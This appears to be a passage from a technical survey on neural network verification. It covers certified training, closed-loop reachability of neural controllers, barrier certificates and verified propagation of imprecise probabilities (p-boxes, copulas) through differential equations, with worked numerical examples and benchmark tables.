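Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pursue this aim with zonotopes. During training, their method encloses all possible outputs for an image in a zonotope. It then pulls the centre towards the correct answer and the other points towards the centre, which shrinks the set. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column counts only images that a single zonotope calculation could verify without splitting, so the figures are not comparable with the certified accuracies above.

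| Training method | Correct | Correct even under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial) | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| IBP | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

Set-based training kept more of the standard accuracy than the two interval methods and verified about as many images. The TRADES network withstood the attack far more often than the others, but the method verified none of its images. On MNIST digits, the TRADES network's output enclosures were on average about 150 times as large as those of the set-based network. On TinyImageNet, the set-based network classified only 17% of the images correctly, and the method verified almost none.

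### Small pixel changes and real variation

All these accuracies are for images in which each pixel changes independently by a small amount. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this robustness property to a well-known paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an image could mislead even the most accurate networks. The property is easy to state and to compare across tools, but it poorly describes how real camera images change. If a camera moves slightly and shifts a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, some colour values change by 255. A limit of 2 excludes this ordinary change but allows countless speckled patterns that no camera would produce.

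Several benchmarks in the competition are meant to represent real variation more directly. MetaRoom uses images of indoor objects and tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves or turns. For every pixel, the designers compute the lowest and highest value over all permitted camera positions. These ranges again form a box, which leaves out the fact that all the pixels change together and would become very wide for larger movements. The permitted movements are therefore tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, but this is little evidence of how a classifier would behave on a robot that drives through a room.

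In the dist_shift benchmark, an image's pixels change together. A generator network takes an image of a digit and a short code, and passes a slanted version of the digit to a classifier. The verifier varies the code, so it considers only images that the generator can produce. Six tools solved all 72 instances, and the classifier failed in eight of them.

The cgan benchmark works similarly with artificial camera images of a vehicle at a given distance. A second part of the network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close enough to the given distance. In 12 of the 20 instances that α,β-CROWN solved, it was not. Because the generators have few uncertain inputs, these more realistic questions can be easier to answer than questions about independent pixels. But the proofs do not cover cases that the generator cannot produce, which might include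 a certain kind of slanted digit or a vehicle in fog.

The objection is therefore strong for image classifiers. A certified accuracy at 2/255 is useful for comparing training methods and verifiers, but it does not show that a network will stay accurate in rain or from a different camera angle. The objection is weaker in control, where the inputs are often a few physical quantities with known limits. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, cover whole ranges of distances and speeds. The cersyve benchmark goes further and tests whether a safety condition for a controlled system holds throughout a bounded set of states. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six properties and refuting the other six.

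Control benchmarks also depend on a model, in this case of the physical system. The lsnc_relu benchmark replaces the equations of a quadrotor's flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers do not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof of stability for this network applies to the original equations only if one can also bound the network's approximation error.

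## Neural networks inside differential equations

A proof about a control network alone bounds the commands that the network can issue. The safety of an aircraft or robot also depends on how it responds to those commands, because its response determines the network's next input. In a *neural network control system*, sensors measure the state x at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and the network N computes a command u = N(x). The command stays constant until the next measurement, while the state follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u). Engineers call the physical part the *plant* and the whole system a *closed loop*.

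A verifier starts from a set of possible states and has to enclose every trajectory the loop can follow over many measurements. Most specifications are *reach-avoid*, meaning that every trajectory must enter a goal set within the time studied and must not enter an unsafe set.

### Why separate bounds fail

Verified methods exist for both parts of the loop, but problems arise if we combine them by bounding the commands with a network verifier, giving the resulting range to a solver for differential equations, and repeating this for every interval. For a one-dimensional example, let x′ = u, with a measurement every half second, so that the state at the next measurement is x⁺ = x + 0.5u. Suppose the network computes u = −x with two ReLU neurons, as max(0, −x) − max(0, x).

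If x lies in [−1, 1], so does u. Using these ranges separately, the solver bounds x⁺ by [−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], because u = −x and therefore x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. After ten measurements, the separate bounds have grown to about ±58, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero. A complete network verifier would not help, since [−1, 1] is already the exact range of u. The excess comes from combinations such as x = 1 with u = 1, which the network never produces. This is the dependency problem again, and it is especially severe here because a controller works by making u counteract x.

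A zonotope preserves much of the link. With x = ε₁, the usual relaxation of the two neurons gives u = −ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, so

x⁺ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.125ε₂ − 0.125ε₃,

which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The range now shrinks by a quarter at every measurement and is down to ±0.056 after ten. That is still much wider than the truth, but it shows that the controller works.

Many tools nevertheless connect two existing programs. Trapiello and colleagues give the example of NNV, which used star sets for the network and CORA for the plant, and point out that such combinations lose the dependencies whenever one program passes its results to the other.

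### Carrying the state through the network

The tightest methods express the command as a function of the state, with a proven error bound. Take the same plant with the smooth controller u = −tanh(x) and x in [−0.5, 0.5]. On this range, tanh(x) differs from x − x³/3 by at most 0.0042, which gives the Taylor model

x⁺ = 0.5x + x³/6 + [−0.0021, 0.0021].

Its range is about ±0.273, compared with the true range of ±0.269 and the ±0.731 that separate bounds would give. At the next measurement, the program substitutes this polynomial for x, so the state remains a function of its starting value throughout the calculation.

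Verisig, an early tool of this kind, turned the network into differential equations. The sigmoid function S satisfies S′ = S(1 − S). For a fixed input z, the function g(t) = S(tz) therefore starts at ½, follows g′ = z·g(1 − g) and equals S(z) at t = 1. A Taylor-model solver can compute a whole layer by solving these equations over one unit of artificial time, then switch to the next layer. Trapiello and colleagues note that this method requires differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU, and that the number of equations grows with the number of neurons. Verisig 2.0 added preconditioning, which limits the growth of a Taylor model's error interval.

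POLAR also carries polynomials with error bounds from layer to layer, and it can approximate activations with Bernstein polynomials, which preserve the shape of a function but converge slowly. For a sigmoid on [−4, 4], Xie and Alanwar calculate that raising the degree from 4 to 64 reduces the error of a Bernstein polynomial from 0.092 to 0.010 and the error of a Chebyshev polynomial from 0.031 to less than 10⁻¹³.

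JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. At each measurement it encloses the Taylor models in a zonotope with twice as many generators as state variables, passes the zonotope through the network and converts the result back. The conversion preserves linear relations between the state variables, but Trapiello and colleagues, who described the method in 2023, say it breaks the dependency between the network's input and output. In the example above, x = 1 could then again occur together with u = 1.

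CORA avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both parts. It replaces every activation function with a polynomial plus an error, so the command contains the same symbols as the state, including their products and powers. When the solver combines the command and the state, linear terms can cancel, as in the example with zonotopes. The solver also keeps nonlinear relations between the two.

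Shared symbols also help determine when and how to split the initial set. Trapiello and colleagues compare the coefficients of the symbols in the final enclosure. Large coefficients on the error symbols show that the enclosure is loose and a split is worthwhile. A large coefficient on an initial symbol shows that the range of this input matters, so that range is a good candidate for halving.

The controller in the loop can also be an optimization algorithm. Le and colleagues study controllers that choose each command by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting a planned sequence of commands to reduce a predicted cost. They treat each adjustment as another step of the dynamical system, with the planned commands as extra state variables. For a simplified quadrotor with ten commands per second and five adjustments per command, five seconds of flight adds 250 of these steps to the physical motion.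 One derivative in the quadrotor's cost calculation has 75 nonlinear terms. For a cart that balances a pole, the corresponding derivative is a fraction with 31,158 terms in its numerator.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

The bounding and splitting methods for isolated networks can also be applied to the entire loop as one long computation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with a program called CLIPPER. For a horizon of 50 steps, CLIPPER chains 50 copies of the controller, with the plant's equations between them. It can then trace linear bounds from the last state back to the first, as CROWN does through the layers of a network. By default, CLIPPER encloses the state in a new box after every step, and it uses the linear bounds across steps, which take more computation, only where the boxes fail to prove the specification.

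The plant's equations contain terms that ordinary network verifiers do not handle as a unit, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER encloses such a term between two planes. It starts from proven bounds at the points of a grid and shifts the planes until all these bounds lie between them. The enclosure is valid for any choice of slopes, so the program can tune them as α-CROWN does. In one test, splitting the term into simple operations and bounding each separately gave an enclosure 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long.

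If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER either splits a neuron or halves the range of a state variable, which it can do at any step. For example, it can separate trajectories that are fast after 15 steps from those that are slow, without having to determine which starting points lead to each group, and then compute new bounds for each group over the rest of the horizon. With 96 pieces in each comparison, allowing these later splits gave final enclosures 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set.

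The benchmarks come from the ARCH-COMP competition, which has a category for neural network control systems. Developers of NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and immrax, a tool based on mixed monotonicity, co-wrote the category's latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The plants in this category follow differential equations, and some switch between several equations. Akinwande and colleagues used twelve instances from the previous edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the differential equations with Euler steps, x⁺ = x + δ·f(x, u), and ran all tools on this simplified version. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to prove each of the eight specifications that appear to be true, with a dash where it found no proof.

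| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | unsupported |
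| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | unsupported |

CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA five. Akinwande and colleagues report ten instances to eight because they also count four false specifications, for which a tool only had to compute enclosures. One of these four was for an airplane with 12 state variables. CLIPPER enclosed its states in 15 seconds and immrax in 61, while CORA failed. CROWN-Reach, which bounds the network with α,β-CROWN and the plant separately, proved only the attitude control specification, but did so faster than any other tool, in 2.4 seconds.

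CLIPPER improves most clearly on OvertPoly, an earlier solver by some of the same researchers that writes the loop as a mixed-integer program and accepts only ReLU controllers. CLIPPER was 50 times as fast on the unicycle and about 800 times as fast on TORA. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER stores it as a box. No tool could prove the docking specification, even though the problem has only four state variables, so the number of variables explains only part of the difficulty.

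A bound proved for Euler steps need not hold for the differential equation. For x′ = x, starting from 1, ten Euler steps of length 0.1 end at 2.594, while the true solution reaches 2.718, so an upper bound of 2.6 is correct for the Euler steps but false for the equation. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the same tools may also rank differently on the original differential equations.

### Wider initial sets

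Xie and Alanwar ask how much uncertainty a method can handle before its enclosures blow up. They ran a polynomial zonotope program on published control benchmarks, once with Taylor expansions and once with Chebyshev expansions. One benchmark was TORA with a sigmoid controller, over a horizon of ten measurements taken 0.5 time units apart. With the published initial set, both versions proved that the system meets its specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits.

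The Taylor and Chebyshev versions differed only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set. With degree-4 expansions, the Taylor version completed the ten measurements for sets up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version for sets up to 102 times as wide. Raising the Taylor degree to 8 did not help. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev. For a set 52 times as wide as the published one, the Taylor enclosures lasted for 32 measurements and the Chebyshev enclosures for 40.

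Whether a proof succeeds can depend on using Chebyshev rather than Taylor expansions. Xie and Alanwar tested both on an oscillator without a neural network, whose damping depends on its position through the factor 1/(1 + x²), for 100 steps of length 0.2. For one initial set, the Taylor enclosures blew up at step 17, but with Chebyshev expansions they proved that the oscillator stays within its limits and settles near zero. On TORA, the two versions did equally well under the published safety limit, because the true states reach the limit before the enclosures become too loose. In most of the other closed loops, the largest certifiable set was only 2% to 22% wider with Chebyshev expansions. Xie and Alanwar first measured a larger gap, which shrank when they gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds.

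These proofs also concern a step formula, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. It is far more accurate than Euler's method, but a proof about the differential equation would still need to bound the method's error at each step and enclose the states between steps.

### Networks with memory

A recurrent controller also uses past measurements, which it summarises in a memory vector h. The same physical state x can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on h, so the verifier has to treat the pair (x, h) as the state. One older approach unrolls the network into a feed-forward network that grows with every step. Another searches for a smaller network that encloses the behaviour of the original, but the accumulated overestimation can make the result inconclusive.

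Zhang and Xu instead compute a hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x₁, xₜ) of an initial state and the state it leads to at step t. When they combine the memory from the previous step with the current input, they match the equations the two sets share, which ensures that the memory and the input come from the same initial state.

The pairs support both forward and backward analysis. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the reachable states at step t. Restricting xₜ to an unsafe region gives every initial state that ends up there, and running the network from one of these produces a concrete counterexample. A convex relaxation could not guarantee a counterexample, because it may include initial states that are safe.

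In the small demonstration, a recurrent network with eight memory units controls two carts connected by springs and dampers. The carts have four state variables, and the calculation covers five steps of 0.1 seconds, with nine unstable neurons by the last step. Zhang and Xu also replaced the carts with a second recurrent network, which had four memory units and was trained on simulated data, so the computed sets are exact for the two networks but not for the carts.

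### Networks as the right-hand side

In a *neural ordinary differential equation*, or neural ODE, a network N gives the rate of change, x′ = N(x). Neural ODEs can describe a plant known only from data, or a controller that acts continuously instead of holding its command. In the first example, holding u = −x for half a second takes x to 0.5x, whereas updating u continuously, so that x′ = −x, takes it to 0.607x.

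The time-stepping methods for differential equations still apply. The Picard check requires an enclosure of N over a box, which any sound network verifier can provide. But the solver needs an enclosure at every step, and the looseness accumulates. For example, x′ = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) is the same equation as x′ = −x, so if x starts in [−1, 1], its true range at t = 1 is ±0.37. Bounding the network with intervals gives at least ±2.72, however short the steps are. With the zonotope relaxation of the two neurons, the bounds approach ±0.61 as the steps shrink.

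Differential inequalities give the exact answer here because they evaluate the network only at the two ends of the range, where its input is a single number. With several state variables, each face of the box fixes only one of them, so the solver again has to bound the network over a range of inputs.

The choice of activation also affects how a solver can handle N. With tanh or sigmoid neurons, N has derivatives of every order, so a Taylor solver can treat it as a very long but ordinary formula. A ReLU network has kinks. Wherever all neurons keep their signs, x′ = N(x) is an affine equation, but the derivative of N jumps when a trajectory crosses a kink, so a Taylor series from one side is not valid on the other. The solver must either split the set at the kink, as it would for a system that switches between equations, or use a less accurate formula for that step.

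### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

All these methods follow the system for a limited time. A *barrier certificate* can prove safety for all time without computing a single trajectory. It is a differentiable function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- Wherever B = 0, the rate of change of B along the solutions is negative.

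To become unsafe, a trajectory that starts at B ≤ 0 would have to cross B = 0 while B was rising or momentarily constant, which the third condition rules out. By the chain rule, B's rate of change is the sum of the terms (∂B/∂xᵢ)·fᵢ(x), so checking the condition requires only the formula for f.

A pendulum with friction, x′ = y, y′ = −x − y, starts with x and y in [−0.5, 0.5]. To prove that x never reaches 1.2, let B = x² + xy + y² − 1. B is at most −0.25 on the initial set and at least 0.08 for x ≥ 1.2. Its rate of change is −(x² + xy + y²), which equals −1 wherever B = 0, so all three conditions hold.

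That the system settles down can be proved with a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every other solution. In the example, V = x² + xy + y² satisfies V′ = −V, so V shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time and the pendulum comes to rest. For networks that hold their commands between measurements, V must instead be smaller at each measurement than at the one before. A network verifier can check such a condition over a region of states, as in the long quadrotor stability proofs with Clip-and-Verify.

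Finding a suitable function is often harder than checking it. One common method trains a network to act as B on sample states and then asks a solver to verify it. If the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, build the verification into the training loss instead. With a small positive constant ε, the loss is the sum of

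- max(0, ε − the lower bound of B over the unsafe states),
- max(0, the upper bound of B over the initial states), and
- max(0, ε + the upper bound of the rate of change of B), for each of the zonotopes that together cover the states with B = 0.

The program computes the bounds by passing zonotopes through the network. Each bound holds for every state in its set, so a loss of zero is a proof, and training can stop. The states with B = 0 form a curved surface that moves whenever training changes the weights, so the program encloses it again in each round by splitting the state space and discarding pieces on which B cannot be zero. On each remaining piece, it also encloses the slopes of B and the values of f, and multiplies these enclosures to bound the rate of change of B.

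Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run produced a certificate, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight variables, the new method took one second and succeeded in all ten runs, while FOSSIL, which alternates between training and verification, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

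The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate test with three architectures and four ways of splitting, the success rate on the slowest system ranged from 0% to 90%. If training does not reach a loss of zero, the system may be safe or unsafe. The network in these experiments is the certificate, and none of the 13 systems tests a large neural controller.

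### Working backwards from failure

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes which starting states are safe instead of checking a given set of them. Let l(x) be positive at safe states and zero or negative at failures. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system reaches from state x between time t and the end of the horizon under worst-case disturbances. V equals l at the end of the horizon, and a partial differential equation determines V at earlier times. Every state with V > 0 at the start is safe.

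*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this to controllers that have only an estimate of the state, for example from camera images. It assumes that the estimation error is bounded but may change in the worst possible way over time. A network verifier bounds the commands that the controller could issue for all estimates near each state, and the equation then uses the most dangerous command within those bounds. This ignores some dependencies between the commands, but any resulting error is conservative. The examples are an aircraft with three state variables that follows the centre line of a taxiway, and a rover with a neural controller.

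The usual solvers compute V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The grid also introduces numerical error, so the computed safe set is verified only with a bound on that error.

### Time, dimensions and guarantees

The methods therefore differ in what they guarantee as well as in speed:

| Approach | What a successful run proves | Time covered | State variables in tests |
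|---|---|---|---|
| Verified flowpipes | Every state lies in the computed sets, including between measurements | Fixed horizon | 2 to 12 in the ARCH-COMP suite, not all solved |
| CLIPPER | The specification holds for the Euler steps | 20 to 50 steps | Proofs for 4 and 6, enclosures for up to 12 |
| Hybrid zonotopes for recurrent networks | The exact states that two networks can reach together | 5 steps | 4, plus 12 memory units |
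| Barrier certificate | No trajectory ever enters the unsafe set | Unlimited | 2 to 9 |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Which starting states are safe, if the numerical error is bounded | Fixed horizon | 3 for the taxiing aircraft |

Flowpipes can sometimes also give a guarantee for unlimited time. If the enclosure at some measurement lies inside the initial set, the flowpipe up to that measurement covers all later times, because the same argument applies again from there. This requires that the controller has no memory and that the plant's equation and disturbances do not change over time. In the first example, the zonotope enclosure, [−0.75, 0.75], lies inside [−1, 1], so a single half-second interval is enough to prove that the state never leaves [−1, 1]. The separate bounds gave [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide to prove this.

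## Propagating imprecise probabilities through differential equations

Flowpipes and barrier certificates can prove that no trajectory fails. But many systems do fail from a small part of their initial set, and an engineer then needs to know how likely the system is to start there. For example, the equation x′ = −x sin t with x(0) in [−1, 1] has the solution x(t) = x(0)·e^(cos t − 1), which returns to its starting value at every multiple of 2π. Suppose the system fails if x lies in [−1, −0.5] or [0, 0.5] at t = 4π. The failure probability is 0 if x(0) is always 0.7, 1 if it is always 0.2, and 0.5 if it is uniformly distributed over [−1, 1]. The range alone therefore gives no sound bound tighter than [0, 1]. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* that an analysis based on sets alone can give only 0, 1 or the whole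 interval [0, 1].

### Why an assumed distribution can mislead

The usual remedy is to assume a distribution, often a normal one. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows how this can go wrong when two satellites approach each other. Operators estimate from noisy tracking data how far apart the satellites will pass. Let D be the estimated distance, R the combined radius of the satellites, and S the standard deviation of the estimate, assumed equal in both directions across the line of approach. The standard calculation treats the true position as normally distributed around the estimate and computes the probability that the distance is less than R.

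For D = 5R, this probability is about 1.5% if S is 3.5R, 0.12% if S is 20R and 0.002% if S is 160R. Worse data thus lower the computed probability of a collision, an effect known as *probability dilution*. The arithmetic is correct, because a wider distribution leaves less probability in a region of fixed size. The answer would also be right if an erratic thruster scattered one satellite's path at random, but poor tracking data do not change how far apart the satellites are.

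Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the computed collision probability is only 1 − e^(−R²/2S²). With S = 10R this is 0.5%, so the analyst will always compute at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites will miss each other, even when they are going to collide. Balch and colleagues say that S is typically more than ten times R, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty in their positions is usually hundreds of metres.

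A lower alarm threshold detects more collisions, but it still fails when S is large relative to R. A group at NASA's Goddard center treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this rule would detect 91.2% of impending head-on collisions at S = 10R and 64.8% at S = 20R, but none once S exceeds 33.74R. For satellites with a combined radius of five metres, that limit is about 170 metres.

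The *false confidence theorem* generalises this example. It applies to any method that turns random data into a bounded probability density for a fixed unknown quantity. For any level of confidence and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement to which the method assigns at least that confidence, at least that often. The proof uses a tiny neighbourhood of the true value. A bounded density gives this neighbourhood almost no probability. Since the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, the false statement that the quantity lies outside the neighbourhood gets nearly all the probability.

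By itself, the false confidence theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because few people ask about an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of an unknown value. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) calls it "only an existence result". The theorem matters in practice when somebody cares about the small region, as in the satellite problem, where the size of the satellites fixes the region.

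One solution is to drop the rule that the two probabilities add up to 1, so that poor data can leave both "collision" and "no collision" with little support. However, *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) warns that some non-additive methods also produce false confidence. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) describes a family of methods that provably do not. For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend a manoeuvre whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids around the two estimated positions overlap, which caps the collision risk at a level the operator chooses.

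The theorem concerns how people get from data to probabilities, a step that comes before any differential equation. A verified propagation method preserves the guarantees of its input bounds, but it cannot correct bounds that were too narrow.

### P-boxes and Dempster–Shafer structures

The *cumulative distribution function* F of a random quantity x gives the probability F(z) that x is at most z. A *p-box*, short for probability box, consists of a lower and an upper such function and represents every distribution whose F lies between them. Suppose x is uniform on an interval of length 1 that starts somewhere between 0 and 0.2. For z between 0.2 and 1, F(z) then lies between z − 0.2 and z, so the probability that x is at most 0.5 lies in [0.3, 0.5]. The p-box also contains non-uniform distributions whose F lies between the two functions. If the two functions coincide, the p-box is an ordinary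 distribution. If the upper function jumps from 0 to 1 at the lower end of a range and the lower function does so at the upper end, the p-box is equivalent to that range.

A *Dempster–Shafer structure* is a finite list of sets, called *focal elements*, each with a share of the probability, called its *mass*. The mass of a focal element may lie anywhere inside it. Gray and colleagues give the example of the focal elements [0, 2], [0.5, 1.3] and [1, 3] with masses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability of a value in [0, 2.5] is then between 0.75 and 1, because the first two focal elements lie entirely inside this interval and the third only overlaps it, so its 0.25 may lie inside or outside.

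The lower bound is the *belief* in the event, the total mass of the focal elements that lie inside it. The upper bound is its *plausibility*, the total mass of those that overlap it. A Dempster–Shafer structure can enclose any p-box. For the p-box of the shifted uniform distribution, an enclosure with four focal elements consists of [0, 0.45], [0.25, 0.7], [0.5, 0.95] and [0.75, 1.2], each with mass 0.25. The first contains every value that can belong to the lowest quarter of the distribution, the second every value that can belong to the next quarter, and so on. More focal elements give a tighter enclosure.

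### Copulas

When several quantities are uncertain, the result also depends on how they vary together. If two parts each have a 10% probability of failing, the probability that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent, 10% if the parts always fail together, and 0% if they never do.

A *copula* describes this dependence separately from the individual distributions. If x and y have distribution functions F and G, the probability that x is at most a and y is at most b equals C(F(a), G(b)), where C is the copula. Abe Sklar proved that such a function exists for every joint distribution. For independent quantities, C(u, v) = uv. The strongest positive dependence has C(u, v) = min(u, v), the strongest negative one has C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0), and every other copula lies between these two. The *Gaussian copula* has the dependence of a joint normal distribution with a given correlation,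 but it can link quantities whose own distributions are not normal.

A program can read off from the copula how much probability a rectangle receives. If x lies between its quantiles u₁ and u₂, and y between its quantiles v₁ and v₂, the probability is the *copula volume*

C(u₂, v₂) − C(u₂, v₁) − C(u₁, v₂) + C(u₁, v₁).

In d dimensions, the sum runs over all 2ᵈ corners of a box, with alternating signs. Gray and colleagues divide one distribution into five equally likely parts and another into three, which gives 15 rectangles. If the quantities were independent, each rectangle would have a mass of 1/15, or 0.067. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of −0.8, the rectangle where both quantities are lowest has a mass of 0.002, and the one where the first is lowest and the second highest has a mass of 0.167.

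### P-boxes in Taylor models

Enszer and colleagues built an early method of this kind on VSPODE's Taylor models. Their program substitutes p-boxes for the uncertain quantities in the polynomials. It does arithmetic on the p-boxes by dividing each one into intervals of equal probability.

In a small example, x has the intervals [1, 3], [2, 5], [3, 5] and [4, 6], and an independent quantity y has [0, 2], [1, 3], [2, 5] and [4, 5], each with probability ¼. Adding every interval of x to every interval of y gives 16 sums, each with probability 1/16. To keep the number of intervals from growing, the program sorts the lower and upper ends separately and merges them in groups of four. This leaves [1, 7], [3, 8], [4, 10] and [6, 11].

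P-boxes have the same two problems as interval arithmetic. Merging widens the p-box after every operation, much like the wrapping effect, and the dependency problem makes x + x wider than 2x. Enszer and colleagues therefore use 100 intervals per p-box, split each into 100 smaller ones, evaluate these separately and join the results. The later *Probability Bounds Analysis for Nonlinear Population Ecology Models*, by Enszer, Măces and Stadtherr, also bounds the polynomial as a whole instead of forming a new p-box after each addition and multiplication.

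One test case is a bioreactor in which microbes grow on a nutrient. The initial cell concentration lies between 0.80 and 0.85 grams per litre, and the maximum growth rate between 1.1 and 1.2 per day. Each of these quantities has a p-box bounded by truncated normal distributions with a known mean and a standard deviation uncertain by almost a factor of two. The probability that the cell concentration exceeds 0.81 grams per litre is between 77% and 90% after 2.5 days, between 50% and 63% after 5 days, between 14% and 24% after 7.5 days, and at most 7% after 10 days.

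The ecology paper models a lake with algae, water fleas that eat them, and zebra mussels. An industrial solvent leaks into the water and harms the fleas. The uncertain quantities are the growth rate of the algae and the rate at which the fleas eat them. In clean water, the algae population after 15 days is certain to be below 4·10¹⁷. The probability that it is below this level is between 76% and 92% with two milligrams of solvent per litre, and between 26% and 36% with four.

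The usual alternative is *second-order Monte Carlo*. Its outer loop picks distributions at random from the p-boxes, and its inner loop simulates the system many times with values drawn from those distributions.

| Model | Uncertain quantities | P-box method | Second-order Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor, four points in time | 2 | 51 s | 62 min |
| Bioreactor with a product | 3 | 4.7 to 39.5 min | 58.5 min |
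| Lake food web, average | 2 | 19 s | 14.5 min |
| Predators and prey, average | 2 | 13 s | 10.8 h |

The Monte Carlo runs used 100 distributions with 10,000 samples each for the two bioreactors, and 100 with 500 samples each for the other two models. The last row exaggerates the usual advantage because MATLAB's standard solver, at its default settings, produced trajectories outside the verified bounds for that model, so Enszer and colleagues had to rerun it with much stricter error tolerances.

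Sampling also gave weaker results. The outer loop tried only uniform or normal distributions, whereas the p-box method covers every shape that fits between the bounds. In a chemical reaction model, some of the distributions computed from 1,000 samples crossed the verified bounds, which shows that 1,000 samples were too few.

The speed advantage shrinks quickly as the number of uncertain quantities grows. With m uncertain quantities and each interval cut into d parts, the work grows as dᵐ. For the bioreactor, which has three uncertain quantities, using 50 parts instead of 100 therefore reduced the running time from 39.5 minutes to 4.7. All the examples also assume that the uncertain quantities are independent. Gray and colleagues add that the method cannot compute failure probabilities, such as the probability of entering a given region at any time during a given period.

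### One flowpipe for all the boxes

Gray and colleagues remove both restrictions. Their method has five steps:

1. Cut the p-box of each starting value into N intervals of equal probability, as in the example with the shifted uniform distribution.
2. Combine the intervals into boxes, one for every combination, and give each box its copula volume as its mass.
3. Compute a single Taylor-model flowpipe for the whole initial set.
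4. For each box, evaluate the Taylor models on that box alone, over the period in which a failure could occur.
5. Compare the resulting set with the failure set. If they overlap, add the box's mass to the plausibility. If the resulting set for some part of the period lies entirely inside the failure set, add the mass to the belief as well.

The third step saves most of the computing time. Dividing each of two starting values into 50 intervals gives 2,500 boxes, and computing a separate flowpipe for each would take far too long. A Taylor model keeps the starting values as symbols, so the program can compute one flowpipe for the whole initial set and substitute each box's range afterwards. The program first discards every part of the flowpipe that does not reach the failure set from any box. However, the Taylor model's error interval has to cover the whole initial set, so the result for a small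 box can be wider than a separate flowpipe would give.

For x′ = −x sin t with a uniform x(0), the four initial intervals [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] are too few to narrow the failure probability. At t = 4π, each interval is back where it started. All four touch the failure set, some only at their endpoints, so the plausibility is 1. The first and third match the two parts of the failure set exactly, but rounding and the error interval make their enclosures slightly larger. No enclosure then lies entirely inside the failure set, so the belief is 0.

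With 100 intervals, each part of the failure set consists of 25 intervals, but the two at its ends extend past it. That leaves 23 in each part and gives a belief of 0.46. Three intervals outside the failure set touch it, so the plausibility is 0.53. With 1,000 intervals, the bounds narrow from [0.46, 0.53] to [0.496, 0.503]. The excess width is proportional to 1/N and comes entirely from the intervals at the edges of the failure set.

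Gray and colleagues also study this equation with a uniform distribution whose lower end is known only to lie in [−1, 0] and whose upper end is known only to lie in [0, 1]. The bounds on the failure probability are again [0, 1], however many intervals are used, because the p-box includes both a uniform distribution on [0, 0.5], which always leads to failure, and one on [−0.5, 0], which practically never does. Tighter bounds would require a p-box that excludes more distributions.

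### Tests on larger systems

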